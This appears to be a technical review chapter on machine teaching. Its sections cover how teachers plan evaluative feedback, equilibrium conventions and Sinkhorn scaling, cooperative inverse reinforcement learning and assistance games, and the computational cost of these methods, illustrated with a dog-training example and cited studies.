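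Suppose one of two unrelated arms pays off 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It tries arm 1 and receives feedback of 1. If the teacher is naive, the learner's belief that arm 1 is better should rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

Now suppose the teacher is planning, and expects the learner to return to arm 1 two times in three after a 1 and one time in three after a 0. With β = 20, the value Peltola and colleagues used in their simulations, the teacher answers 1 with probability 0.996 if arm 1 is better and 0.004 if it is worse. A single 1 therefore raises the learner's belief that arm 1 is better to 0.996. A naive teacher would have to give fourteen more 1s than 0s for this arm to raise the belief that far.

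The same inference is dangerous if the teacher is naive. A naive teacher answers 1 about the worse arm 40 per cent of the time, and the learner would then become almost certain of the wrong conclusion.

Peltola and colleagues guard against this with a mixture model, in which the probability of an answer is

(1 − w) × P(answer from a naive teacher) + w × P(answer from a planning teacher).

The learner starts by treating every weight w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates its beliefs about w and θ together. In the two-arm example, the first 1 now raises its belief only to 0.80. If it tries arm 1 again and receives 0, it has reason to lower its estimate of w, because a naive teacher would give that pair of answers 24 per cent of the time and the planner only about 1 per cent.

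### How the planning models performed

Peltola and colleagues simulated a search for a target word. In each of 100 runs, the learner had 100 words to choose from and could ask 30 questions. The target yielded a reward 98 per cent of the time and a completely unrelated word less than 2 per cent, so a naive teacher answered 0 to most words and the learner learned little about where to look.

A planning teacher helped even a learner that took the answers literally, and it was considerably more helpful to one that expected a plan. With a naive teacher, however, the learner that expected a plan did markedly worse than the literal one. The mixture learner did about as well with each teacher as a learner that had assumed the right one from the start. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) similarly warns that when a learner learns from a teacher's choice of examples, a wrong assumption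 about how the teacher chooses can cancel the benefit of making an assumption at all.

Planning three or four steps ahead was noticeably better than planning one. Planning helped a literal learner less when more of the words had a good chance of yielding a reward. This is expected, because a naive teacher's answers are already more informative in that case. Performance also fell when the simulated planner was much more careless.

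Ten students and researchers then took the teacher's role. For each of 20 target words, the participant answered up to 15 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this word relevant?" from the system. Each participant worked with both a mixture learner and a literal one, without knowing which was which. The mixture learner collected more reward, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions.

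This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the participants were planning. The literal learner assumes that people answer at random in proportion to a word's relevance, so they would sometimes say yes and sometimes no to the same fairly relevant word. Hardly anyone answers like that, and the mixture learner may have done better partly because it allowed for more consistent answers.

Other evidence does suggest that people consider how a system will react. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants used a music player that recommended songs. Those told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on how long they listened. They were evidently trying to influence later recommendations, though this doesn't show how many steps ahead they were thinking.

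All the simulated planners knew exactly how their learner worked. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, dropped that assumption for a teacher who gives demonstrations. Their simulated teacher first watched the learner in a simple setting to infer its goal and how far it could see, then chose the demonstration that best balanced usefulness and effort. Learners did better with this teacher than with one that ignored differences between learners, especially when the teacher's inferences were accurate. A teacher who gives evaluative feedback could also watch the learner first, and might use early feedback to find out how the learner responds to it.

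### Teaching a reward-maximising learner

A plan is just as useful with a learner that simply collects feedback. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, calculated how long the best possible lesson would take. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it changes one entry:

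new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q in s′),

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it tries one of the others at random.

The teacher can see the table and give rewards of any size, so one large enough reward or punishment can move the action the learner just took to the top or bottom of the learner's ranking for that state. The length of the lesson then depends on what else the teacher controls. In the formulas, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps before the learner returns to the start. D is the number of steps needed to reach the most remote state, and p is the smallest probability of any possible move. The last two formulas leave out a constant factor.

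| Level | What the teacher controls besides the reward | Average steps needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner's action and every state it visits | S |
| 2 | Every state it visits | S(A − 1) |
| 3 | Which of the possible next states follows an action | SAH × (1 ÷ (1 − ε))^D |
| 4 | Nothing | SAH × (1 ÷ (p(1 − ε)))^D |

A level 1 teacher puts the learner in each state once, makes it take the right action and rewards it. At level 2 the learner chooses its own actions, and in the hardest case it ranks the right one last. The teacher then has to punish each of the other A − 1 actions until only the right one is left. Random exploration doesn't change the average number of visits needed in this case, because the visits saved when the learner happens to try the right action early exactly offset those wasted on actions the teacher has already punished.

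From level 3 onwards, the learner has to reach a state before the teacher can teach it anything there. The hardest case is a chain of states in which any wrong step leads to a dead end, where the learner is stuck until it returns to the start. If ε is 0.1, the learner needs about three attempts on average to finish a chain of 10 states, and 194 to finish a chain of 50. If each correct step also works only half the time, which matters at level 4, a chain of 10 takes about 2,900 attempts. A learner with an expert teacher is therefore easiest to teach if it never explores, although a learner on its own needs to explore.

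The dog's owner is a level 4 teacher. The result of every step on the path is certain, so p is 1 and the owner does no worse than a level 3 teacher would.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm, NavTeach, that achieves the bounds for levels 3 and 4. It first teaches the learner a route to a state, even if the route goes against the target policy, and then teaches the right action there. It teaches the far end of each branch before the states leading to it, so that later routes never pass through a state it has already finished teaching. If the learner enters one anyway, the teacher gives exactly the reward that leaves the learner's estimate unchanged. On the path, the owner would first teach the dog to back up to tile 1, and then teach "forward" on tiles 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

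A teacher who can demonstrate avoids most of this work, because a good demonstration passes through the important states and the learner doesn't have to try every wrong action. Zhang and colleagues conclude that demonstration needs the fewest steps, feedback needs more, and learning alone needs the most. The ranking is rough because their feedback results are for learning the target policy exactly, while the results they cite for the other two are for getting close to the best policy.

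These lessons also require a teacher who can give unlimited rewards, and Zhang and colleagues leave the case of limited rewards open. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) describes a more modest strategy that allows limits. In each round, the teacher chooses the rewards that will most improve the learner's policy at its next update, subject to constraints such as a maximum size or a structure simple enough for people to understand. The rewards must also keep the target policy optimal, so the teacher can't create a cycle that is worth more than following that policy.

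Their measure favours rewards in places that the learner visits often and where it is undecided. Suppose the dog visits two tiles equally often and mistakes are equally bad on both, but it steps forward half the time on one and 95 per cent of the time on the other. The same difference in reward between "forward" and "back" then counts about 28 times as much on the first tile as on the second. Rewards on a tile the dog never visits count for nothing, however much it has to learn there. A teacher who looks only one update ahead would therefore have no reason to lead the dog away from the door.

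### How well people plan such lessons

Chuang and colleagues asked 749 people to teach the four-tile lesson by giving feedback on a slider from −1 to 1. Each participant trained three dogs for at most 40 steps each. People did best with a Q-learner that ignored future rewards (γ = 0), but only about half of those dogs learned the full policy. The successful lessons took about 21 steps. With γ = 0.9, fewer than a quarter of the dogs learned it.

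People adapted their feedback as the lesson went on. For each participant, the researchers simulated 1,000 dogs that received that person's responses to each step in shuffled order. None of these dogs learned the policy, so the timing of the feedback must have mattered.

The action-signalling learners, which had been the easiest to teach in the experiments by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, succeeded only 26 to 33 per cent of the time. One of them chose the action with the highest average feedback, which makes it a Q-learner with γ = 0 whose learning rate falls with experience. It differed from the most successful learner only in discounting old feedback more slowly, which is a handicap when a lesson starts by teaching the wrong thing. Suppose the owner scolds a step three times with −1 and later praises it once with +1. The successful learner, with a learning rate of 0.9, now values the step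 at +0.8, while the averaging learner still values it at −0.5. Treating every signal as lasting evidence works well with a teacher who always comments accurately on the action, but badly with one who says something false for the sake of the lesson.

The comparison with the optimal teacher makes people look somewhat worse than they were. Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because they learned in fewer steps than the optimal teacher needs, which the researchers attributed to luck. But the optimal teacher's figure of 11 steps is an average, so it must include some equally lucky runs. They also prove that an optimal teacher can teach every Q-learner equally fast, but the proof allows rewards of any size. The slider limited the rewards people could give, so some of their difficulty with far-sighted dogs may have come from that limit rather than from their planning.

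### Choosing a small set of feedback

If the learner stores all the feedback from a lesson and infers one reward function from it, the order of the feedback matters less. The teacher then has to choose a small set of signals that together leave little doubt about that reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with four types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, corrections, and emergency stops.

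In these models, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a goal or contact with lava. If the teacher never makes a mistake, all four types of feedback help the learner narrow down the reward by ruling out possible sets of weights. For example, preferring one route to another rules out every set of weights under which the second route would score higher.

The most useful type of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In tests with 1 to 20 items, demonstrations always left the fewest possibilities, because each one shows that an action is at least as good as all the alternatives. Comparisons did nearly as well with 15 to 20 items, and they are the most informative type when feedback is unlimited, because they can also rank two bad routes. Stops were the least informative throughout these tests, since each one compares an attempt only with an interrupted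 version of itself.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. Suppose every route through a garden begins by crossing the same flowerbed. The dog can't learn how much the owner minds it walking on flowers, no matter how many of these routes the owner ranks. A second garden with a path around the flowerbed would make this easy to teach.

Their algorithm, HSCOT (hierarchical set cover optimal teaching), therefore starts by choosing environments. It lists everything the available feedback could rule out, then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most items still on the list. It then chooses individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. The researchers tested it on two sets of 50 simulated environments, holding out ten from each set. In the held-out environments, learners taught by HSCOT performed perfectly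 in a simple grid world and almost perfectly in a world with lava. Learners that received the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse in both. HSCOT also needed fewer environments, for example an average of 4.3 instead of 5.2 when teaching the grid world by demonstration.

Random selection is a weak baseline, and HSCOT's teacher has much more freedom than a dog's owner, who can't decide which two routes the dog will take. Mistaken feedback is a bigger problem. Each piece of feedback permanently rules out some weights, so a single wrong comparison could eliminate the true reward. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

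## Solving for teacher and learner together

The planning teacher in the previous section knew how its learner would react, but often neither side's behaviour is fixed. An owner would praise a different dog differently, and a dog would interpret the same praise differently if it came from a different owner. One way to solve for both strategies at once is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own.

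### Why several conventions can work

Suppose an owner can whistle or clap to tell their dog whether its last step was right. If the owner whistles after right steps and the dog takes a whistle to mean "right", neither has a reason to change. But the same holds if a whistle means "wrong" and a clap means "right". With three signals and three meanings, there are six codes that work perfectly, and with five of each there are 120.

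In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) measure success by the average probability that the learner reaches the conclusion the teacher intended. An owner and dog who share a code score 1. If they use opposite codes, they score 0, which is worse than the 1/2 they would get if the dog ignored the signals. Ignoring the signals can also be an equilibrium, because a dog has no reason to listen to an owner who whistles at random, and the owner has no reason to choose signals carefully if the dog isn't listening.

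*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button. Matching the colours and reversing them would work equally well if the person and the robot both expected the same code, but matching seems more natural. People tend to settle on the convention that stands out, which economists call a focal point.

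A learner can sometimes work out what its feedback means from the task itself. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that starts without knowing this, such as a prosthetic arm that receives its user's brain signals. The learner assumes that the signal depends only on whether its action succeeded. It then looks for a policy and an interpretation of the signals that together make the policy appear to beat random behaviour by the widest margin.

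Suppose one of four possible steps is right, so random steps succeed 25 per cent of the time. Under the correct reading, a perfect policy beats random steps by 75 percentage points. Under the reversed reading, a policy that always fails looks perfect, but random steps seem to succeed 75 per cent of the time, so the lead is 25 points. The learner picks the reading with the larger lead, which is the correct one. On the three-tile path, where the dog has only two steps to choose from, both leads are 50 points and the learner can't tell the readings apart this way. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes related learners that work out the task and the meaning of a teacher's unfamiliar symbols at the same time.

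### Scaling a table of signals

Most teachers and learners start with some shared idea of what "good" means. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) represents this common ground as a table with a row for each signal and a column for each hypothesis. Each entry measures how well the signal fits the hypothesis. The learner divides each row by its total to turn the entries into beliefs. The teacher divides each column by its total to turn them into probabilities of giving each signal. Repeating the two steps is called Sinkhorn scaling, and it solves the pedagogical equations of Shafto and colleagues with a rationality parameter of 1.

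Suppose a generous owner praises 90 per cent of right steps and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and otherwise stays silent. The "praise" row is 0.9 and 0.5, so a dog that considers right and wrong equally likely concludes from praise that its step was right with probability 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The "silence" row is 0.1 and 0.5, so after silence that probability is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. The column for a right step now contains 0.64 and 0.17, and dividing each by their total gives the owner a 0.79 chance of praising such a step. The table shows two full rounds and the limit.

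| Stage | Chance of praise after a right step | Chance of praise after a wrong step | Belief in "right" after praise | Belief in "right" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Round 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Round 2 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Praise becomes more informative because the owner stops giving it for wrong steps. Silence becomes slightly less informative because this version of the scaling pushes the owner towards using both signals equally often. The pair's score on the measure of success above rises from 0.595 to 0.625.

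The result is determined by the starting table's cross-ratio, which is the product of the two entries that support "praise means right" divided by the product of the other two. Here it is (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 9. Dividing a row or column by its total doesn't change the cross-ratio, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. In the limit, every row and column adds up to 1, so if p is the chance of praise after a right step, p² ÷ (1 − p)² = 9 and p = 0.75.

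The cross-ratio also shows which convention a literal starting point leads to. If the ratio is above 1, praise ends up meaning "right", and if it is below 1, "wrong". If it is exactly 1, the signals start out uninformative and stay that way, because the scaling can only refine a meaning the parties already share.

Common priors also matter. Suppose the owner and the dog both know that the dog steps correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the owner still uses the two signals equally often. With the same starting table, the dog's belief in "right" ends up at 0.94 after praise and 0.66 after silence. After silence, this dog thinks it was probably right, whereas the dog in the table thinks it was probably wrong. An owner and a dog with different ideas of the dog's skill can therefore misunderstand each other even if they agree on the starting table.

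### Optimal transport, convergence and the number of rounds

Optimal transport is the study of how to move a pile of earth, or any other distribution, into a new shape with the least effort. Wang and colleagues treat communication as moving probability from hypotheses to signals. Pairing signal d with hypothesis h costs

C(d, h) = −ln P_learner(h | d) + the expense of giving d,

so a signal is costly if it would leave the learner doubting the truth. The best plan P minimises

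total cost − (1 ÷ λ) × entropy of P,

where the entropy is higher the more evenly the plan spreads probability across the table. A known result is that Sinkhorn scaling of the table exp(−λC) gives this plan. If signals are free, that table is just the learner's beliefs raised to the power λ, so λ acts as a rationality parameter. With λ = 2, the cross-ratio in the example becomes 81 and the owner ends up praising 90 per cent of right steps and 10 per cent of wrong ones.

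This link lets researchers use existing proofs and fast algorithms. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes this as an opening for exchange between engineering and the study of human communication. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that the scaling converges for any table without an empty row or column. If there are as many signals as hypotheses, the result is a perfect code when there is exactly one way to give every hypothesis its own permitted signal. The faint-praise example meets this condition because "very good" has to be reserved for the best action, which leaves "good" for an acceptable one and "bad" for a wrong one.

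The number of rounds has a larger effect in the rational speech act model because the speaker applies the rationality parameter α in every round. If α is 2, a cross-ratio of 9 becomes 81 and then 6,561, so the code quickly becomes almost perfect. If α is 0.5, the ratio falls to 3, then 1.7, and eventually to 1, where praise carries no information. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that α = 1 is the threshold between these outcomes when signals are free, meanings are equally likely, there are as many signals as meanings, and the table has no zeros. Their result refuted a common belief that each extra round of reasoning must improve communication, since extra rounds at a low α can destroy a useful convention.

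### How much disagreement the solution tolerates

A teacher and a learner never have exactly the same table, but Wang and colleagues proved that as the differences between their tables and priors shrink to zero, so do the differences between their plans. They also simulated pairs in which one party's table had errors in 3 per cent of its entries. Pairs that kept scaling until the tables converged handled the errors better than pairs that stopped after one round, and the advantage grew with table size.

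The proof doesn't establish how small a disagreement has to be. In one of their examples, the teacher starts from the first table below and the learner from the second:

| Signal | Teacher's entries for the three hypotheses | Learner's entries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 5, 0 | 1, 5, 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 1, 6 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0, 1 |

The teacher's table allows only one complete code, in which each signal stands for the hypothesis with the same number. The learner's extra 0.1 allows a second code, whose entries multiply to 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for the teacher's code. With λ = 1, the learner understands the teacher only 41 per cent of the time. Even if the extra entry were 0.001, the figure would be only 76 per cent. Raising λ makes a convention more precise when the teacher and learner share it, but with the 0.1 present, success falls towards zero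 because the learner commits ever more firmly to the wrong code.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine carry out a task together, and the person teaches only as much as helps the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which both players receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows, such as the dish they want to cook. Both players know the prior probability of each possible θ. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so neither teaching nor learning has to be added as a separate objective.

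The signals in these games are task actions, such as chopping a tomato, and not grades. Fisac and colleagues model the person's choice of action as

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where s is the state, b is the robot's belief about θ, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and Q is the best total reward the team can then expect. The person is pedagogic because Q takes into account what the robot will learn. The robot is pragmatic because it applies Bayes' rule to this model of the person. It then picks the action with the highest expected Q. The values depend on the robot's interpretation and the interpretation depends on the values, so the method solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the task. For large tasks, an exact solution is usually too expensive.

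In their cooking example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A robot that assumes she acts without regard to its beliefs does not infer this from the same actions.

Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the team would cook the right dish out of four. With β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a conventional robot and a person who ignored what the robot would infer. With a much more erratic person (β = 1), the success rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent, respectively. The simulated people behaved as their robots expected, so these figures show how much a good convention helps partners who already share it.

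A grade fits the same equations if it is treated as an action that changes only the learner's belief, so the same mutual reasoning applies to evaluative feedback. Her wait conveys information much as an owner's silence does. But task actions have a natural meaning that grades lack. Spinach is useful in the salad and useless in the soup whatever anyone believes, while "good" is informative only if the teacher and learner already roughly agree on what it means.

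### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify assistance games in which a short chain of reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium. The chain alternates between models of a human (H) and a robot (R):

- H0 works towards the goal as if alone, choosing better actions more often.
- R1 assumes that the human is H0, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and usually picks the action that looks best.
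- H2 chooses actions in the expectation that the robot will respond as R1 does.
- R3 assumes that the human is H2, updates its belief accordingly, and picks the best response.

Their example is a building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one more block, followed by the robot. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1.

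An H0 who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either position is equally good. If R1 starts with a belief b in the wide shape and sees a block at the side, its new belief is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ 2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

A belief of 0.25 can therefore rise only to 0.4, however rational R1 assumes the human to be. More generally, if k actions are best for the true goal and m for the alternative, and the observed action is best for both, the limit is mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)). The literal learner in the faint-praise example has a similar limit, since after hearing "good" it can be at most 2/3 sure that its action was merely acceptable.

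When b is below 1/3, the ceiling prevents a human who wants the wide shape from getting it. If the human places a block at the side, R1 still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its own block on top. If the human places a block on top, R1 assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and completes it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this situation, meaning that no human action would correct it.

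H2 resolves this by considering R1's occasional mistakes. Suppose b is 0.25 and R1's rationality parameter is 1. After a block at the side, R1 also chooses the side with probability 0.40, and after a block on top, it chooses the top with probability 0.12. H2's expected rewards are then as follows.

| Human's first move | If the goal is the wide shape | If the goal is the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
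| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A fully rational H2 therefore chooses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. R3's inference accounts for this, so a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to 1. If H2 is less reliable, with a rationality parameter of 5, the belief rises to 0.86. With a parameter of 1, it reaches only 0.40, about the same as R1's ceiling.

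For the result to be optimal, the game must meet two conditions, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pair action-separability. Each possible goal must have its own best actions for H2, none of them shared with another goal. After choosing one of those actions, the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The result is then optimal because the human's first action reveals the goal and the team goes on to get the highest possible reward, so neither player can improve on its strategy. In the example, side followed by side completes the wide shape, and top followed by side completes the tall one, for the full reward of 2 in each case.

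A program can check both conditions by going through every combination of goal, human action and robot action. The first condition fails whenever there are more goals than human actions, because some goals must then share a signal. Such cases would need several steps, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave them to future work.

The solution also relies on R1 being imperfect. If R1 always chose its best action, it would complete the tall shape whatever the human did, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either move and the signal would disappear. If R1 is nearly perfect, H2's preference for the correct signal is tiny. With a prior of 0.01 and a rationality parameter of 10 for R1, it is worth about a hundred-millionth of a block. Only an infinitely rational human would act on so small a difference. This problem doesn't arise when b is at least 1/3.

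The experimental results are calculations for this one example. As the assumed human becomes more rational, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling while R3's approaches certainty. The results also show how rational the human must be for different versions of R1. They confirm the algebra, but no people took part, so they can't show whether anyone would choose a block's position as a signal. Critics of pragmatic robots have raised a related worry about people who don't intend to teach.

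Applying the construction to praise requires a different starting point. An H0 who works alone has no use for grades, so it is indifferent between "good" and "bad" whatever the goal. R1 would therefore learn nothing from either word, H2 would have no reason to prefer one, and R3 would learn nothing either. If a literal teacher, whose grades are accurate, replaces H0, R1 can learn from the grades and H2 has a reason to choose between them.

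### Whether strangers should aim for equilibrium

An equilibrium is a natural standard for partners who can agree on a convention beforehand, or for a designer who controls both sides, but strangers can't coordinate in this way. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and give hints. Programs that train together develop arbitrary conventions and score highly. They often play very badly with people or with programs from a separate training run, because each side is following an excellent strategy for a different equilibrium.

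Their alternative starts from a fixed policy, usually random play. At the first level, a player interprets past moves as if that policy had produced them, but plans as if everyone will act sensibly from now on. From a hint that a card is green, the player then learns only the card's color, not that it is safe to play. For a given starting policy and degree of randomness in choice, this method has a unique solution, so separate training runs should arrive at compatible strategies. The first level averaged 20.92 points out of 25 without any conventions. Further levels, which each interpret past moves as coming from the level below, cooperated even better with a program that imitated human players.

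In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) also obtained competitive results with unfamiliar partners by training all levels of a hierarchy at the same time. Both studies support building up from a shared starting point over searching for any equilibrium that works. The parallel with feedback is imperfect because the rules of Hanabi require every hint to be true, while praise may be inaccurate.

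Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reasoned only a few levels deep, and less deeply when they expected their partners to be inexperienced. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the speech act model with people's guesses about which of three objects a speaker meant. The model fitted best after one round (a correlation of 0.98) and worse after many. But a modified version fitted almost as well after five rounds, so we can't tell from these data how deeply people were reasoning.

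Wang and colleagues offer some evidence for scaling the table to its limit. If "two of the apples are red" literally means "at least two", this scaling yields "exactly two", which is how people understand it, while a single round with λ = 1 leaves considerable ambiguity. However, people may have learned that "two" means exactly two, in which case they would need no recursion to reach that reading.

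For a teacher and learner who have just met, it is usually safer to stop one or two rounds from the literal meaning. In the generous-owner example, the first round achieves over nine-tenths of the available improvement. In the faint-praise example, where the limit is a perfect code, it achieves less than half, so stopping early can lose much of the improvement. But a dog that went to the limit with a literal teacher would be certain, after every "good", that its action was not the best.

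## What the calculations cost and how to reduce them

The dog on the three-tile path has only eight possible target policies, so it can easily keep a probability for each. With 20 states and four actions there are 4²⁰ policies, or about 1.1 trillion. A list of their probabilities would fill almost nine terabytes, and a computer that updated a billion of them a second would take 18 minutes to process one word of praise. Recursion and planning require even more computation. Some ways of reducing the computation leave the learner's conclusions unchanged, while others make them less accurate.

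### Storing beliefs about what the teacher wants

A learner can avoid listing every policy by keeping separate beliefs about each state. With 20 states and four actions, it needs only 80 numbers, and each signal changes four of them. This gives the same answer as the full list if the learner's initial beliefs about different states are independent and each signal depends only on the right action in the state where the learner acted. The probability of any policy is then the product of 20 of the 80 numbers, one from each state. Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave a learner a uniform prior over 2,592 policies, and that learner meets both conditions. It had to choose among two, three or four moves on each of eight tiles, so 22 numbers would have been enough.

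The drawback is that the learner then can't use a signal in one state to learn about any other. A list of possible goals, like the four gates on the lawn, preserves the connections between states, but the learner has to work out what each goal implies. It can do so by value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the formula for Q until the values stop changing. If the result of every move is certain, one sweep through the 20 states of a five-by-four grid, with four actions in each, takes 80 calculations. Ten sweeps are more than enough, so planning for 20 possible goals takes at most 16,000 calculations. The learner does this once, before the lesson, and then needs only about 20 multiplications per signal. Planning for the simulation described earlier, with 192 hypotheses and 225 squares, would take about five million calculations at 30 sweeps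 per hypothesis, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

The number of hypotheses about reward weights grows much faster. If each weight can take ten values, three features give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. Each combination needs its own planning run.

### Adding recursion

Recursive reasoning about a single signal takes little computation. The learner's action is already fixed, so the table has only a row for each hypothesis and a column for each signal. With 20 goals and three signals, it has 60 entries. Each level of reasoning, by the teacher or the learner, takes one pass over the table, so ten levels take about 600 calculations. If the learner has separate beliefs about each state, the table has only four rows, one for each possible right action, and three columns. The other 19 states can be left out because the learner's beliefs about them affect every signal's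 score equally and cancel when the teacher compares signals.

The amount of computation rises steeply if the teacher chooses a whole lesson with the learner's final conclusion in mind. Each column of the table is then a sequence of feedback. With three possible signals at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, so a table with 20 goals has about 1.2 million entries. This table covers only one sequence of actions by the learner. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million action sequences, and a complete plan would have to cover about 62 billion combinations of actions and feedback.

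A teacher who plans for a literal learner can avoid much of this work, because many histories leave such a learner with the same beliefs. On the three-tile path, two actions and three signals at each of ten steps give about 60 million histories. But if the dog uses Advise and knows that only one action is right on each tile, its beliefs depend only on the net evidence for "forward" on each tile. Ten signals can produce at most 1,561 combinations of net evidence, and the dog can be on any of three tiles, so the owner has fewer than 5,000 situations to plan for. This shortcut fails with a pragmatic learner that considers why its owner praised first and scolded later, because the order of the feedback then also affects its beliefs.

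### Planning over beliefs in an assistance game

The robot in an assistance game has to plan without knowing the person's goal. Its task is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent can't see part of the state and plans according to its beliefs about it. Here the hidden part is the goal, and the person's actions are evidence about it. Unusually, the person chooses her actions partly for their effect on the robot's beliefs, so the robot can't treat her as a fixed part of its surroundings.

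A program can get around this by imagining a coordinator who controls both players. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible goal. The game then becomes an ordinary POMDP, but the coordinator has

(human actions)^(number of goals) × (robot actions)

options at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to skip nearly all of these options. The person knows her goal, so once the program has fixed how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can work out her best action for each goal separately. If every pair of actions has a certain result, the value of a robot plan σ in state s, when the goal is θ, is

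V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max V(σ(a_H), s′, θ),

where the maximum is over the human actions a_H, σ(a_H) is the rest of the robot's plan after it sees a_H, and s′ is the next state. The maximum takes the place of all the coordinator's rules, which leaves only the robot's own actions to choose from. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting plan is still optimal. The method also works for a person who makes mistakes, provided that the program can calculate the probability of each of her actions from its value. It then replaces the maximum with an average weighted by those probabilities.

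The modified Bellman update was tested on a cooking task in which only the person knew the recipe. With two ingredients, each player had three actions: adding the first, adding the second, or adding neither. The table shows how many options the coordinator would have had and how long each method took to find the best robot policy.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Time with the ordinary update | Time with the modified update |
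|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

When they added a third ingredient, the ordinary method failed to finish in two hours and the modified one took five seconds.

The update removes the exponential growth in the number of goals, but not the growth in the number of plans. A robot plan consists of an action and a further plan for each thing the person might do next. If the robot and the person each have three actions, there are 3 plans that last one step, 81 that last two, 1.6 million that last three and about 10¹⁹ that last four. The program solved the cooking tasks by discarding any plan that is never the best one for any belief, but in larger tasks too many plans may remain. Lazarski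 and Fernández Fisac still consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while helping someone.

### What the hardness results cover

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and none exists if the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP is true.

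Finding the shortest possible lesson is NP-hard in general. When each signal rules out certain hypotheses, finding the smallest set of signals that rules out every wrong one is the set cover problem. The HSCOT algorithm described earlier approximates the solution by repeatedly choosing the signal that rules out the most remaining hypotheses. With 191 wrong hypotheses, the resulting set is never more than 5.8 times as large as the smallest one, and it is often much closer. This guarantee assumes that the feedback contains no mistakes.

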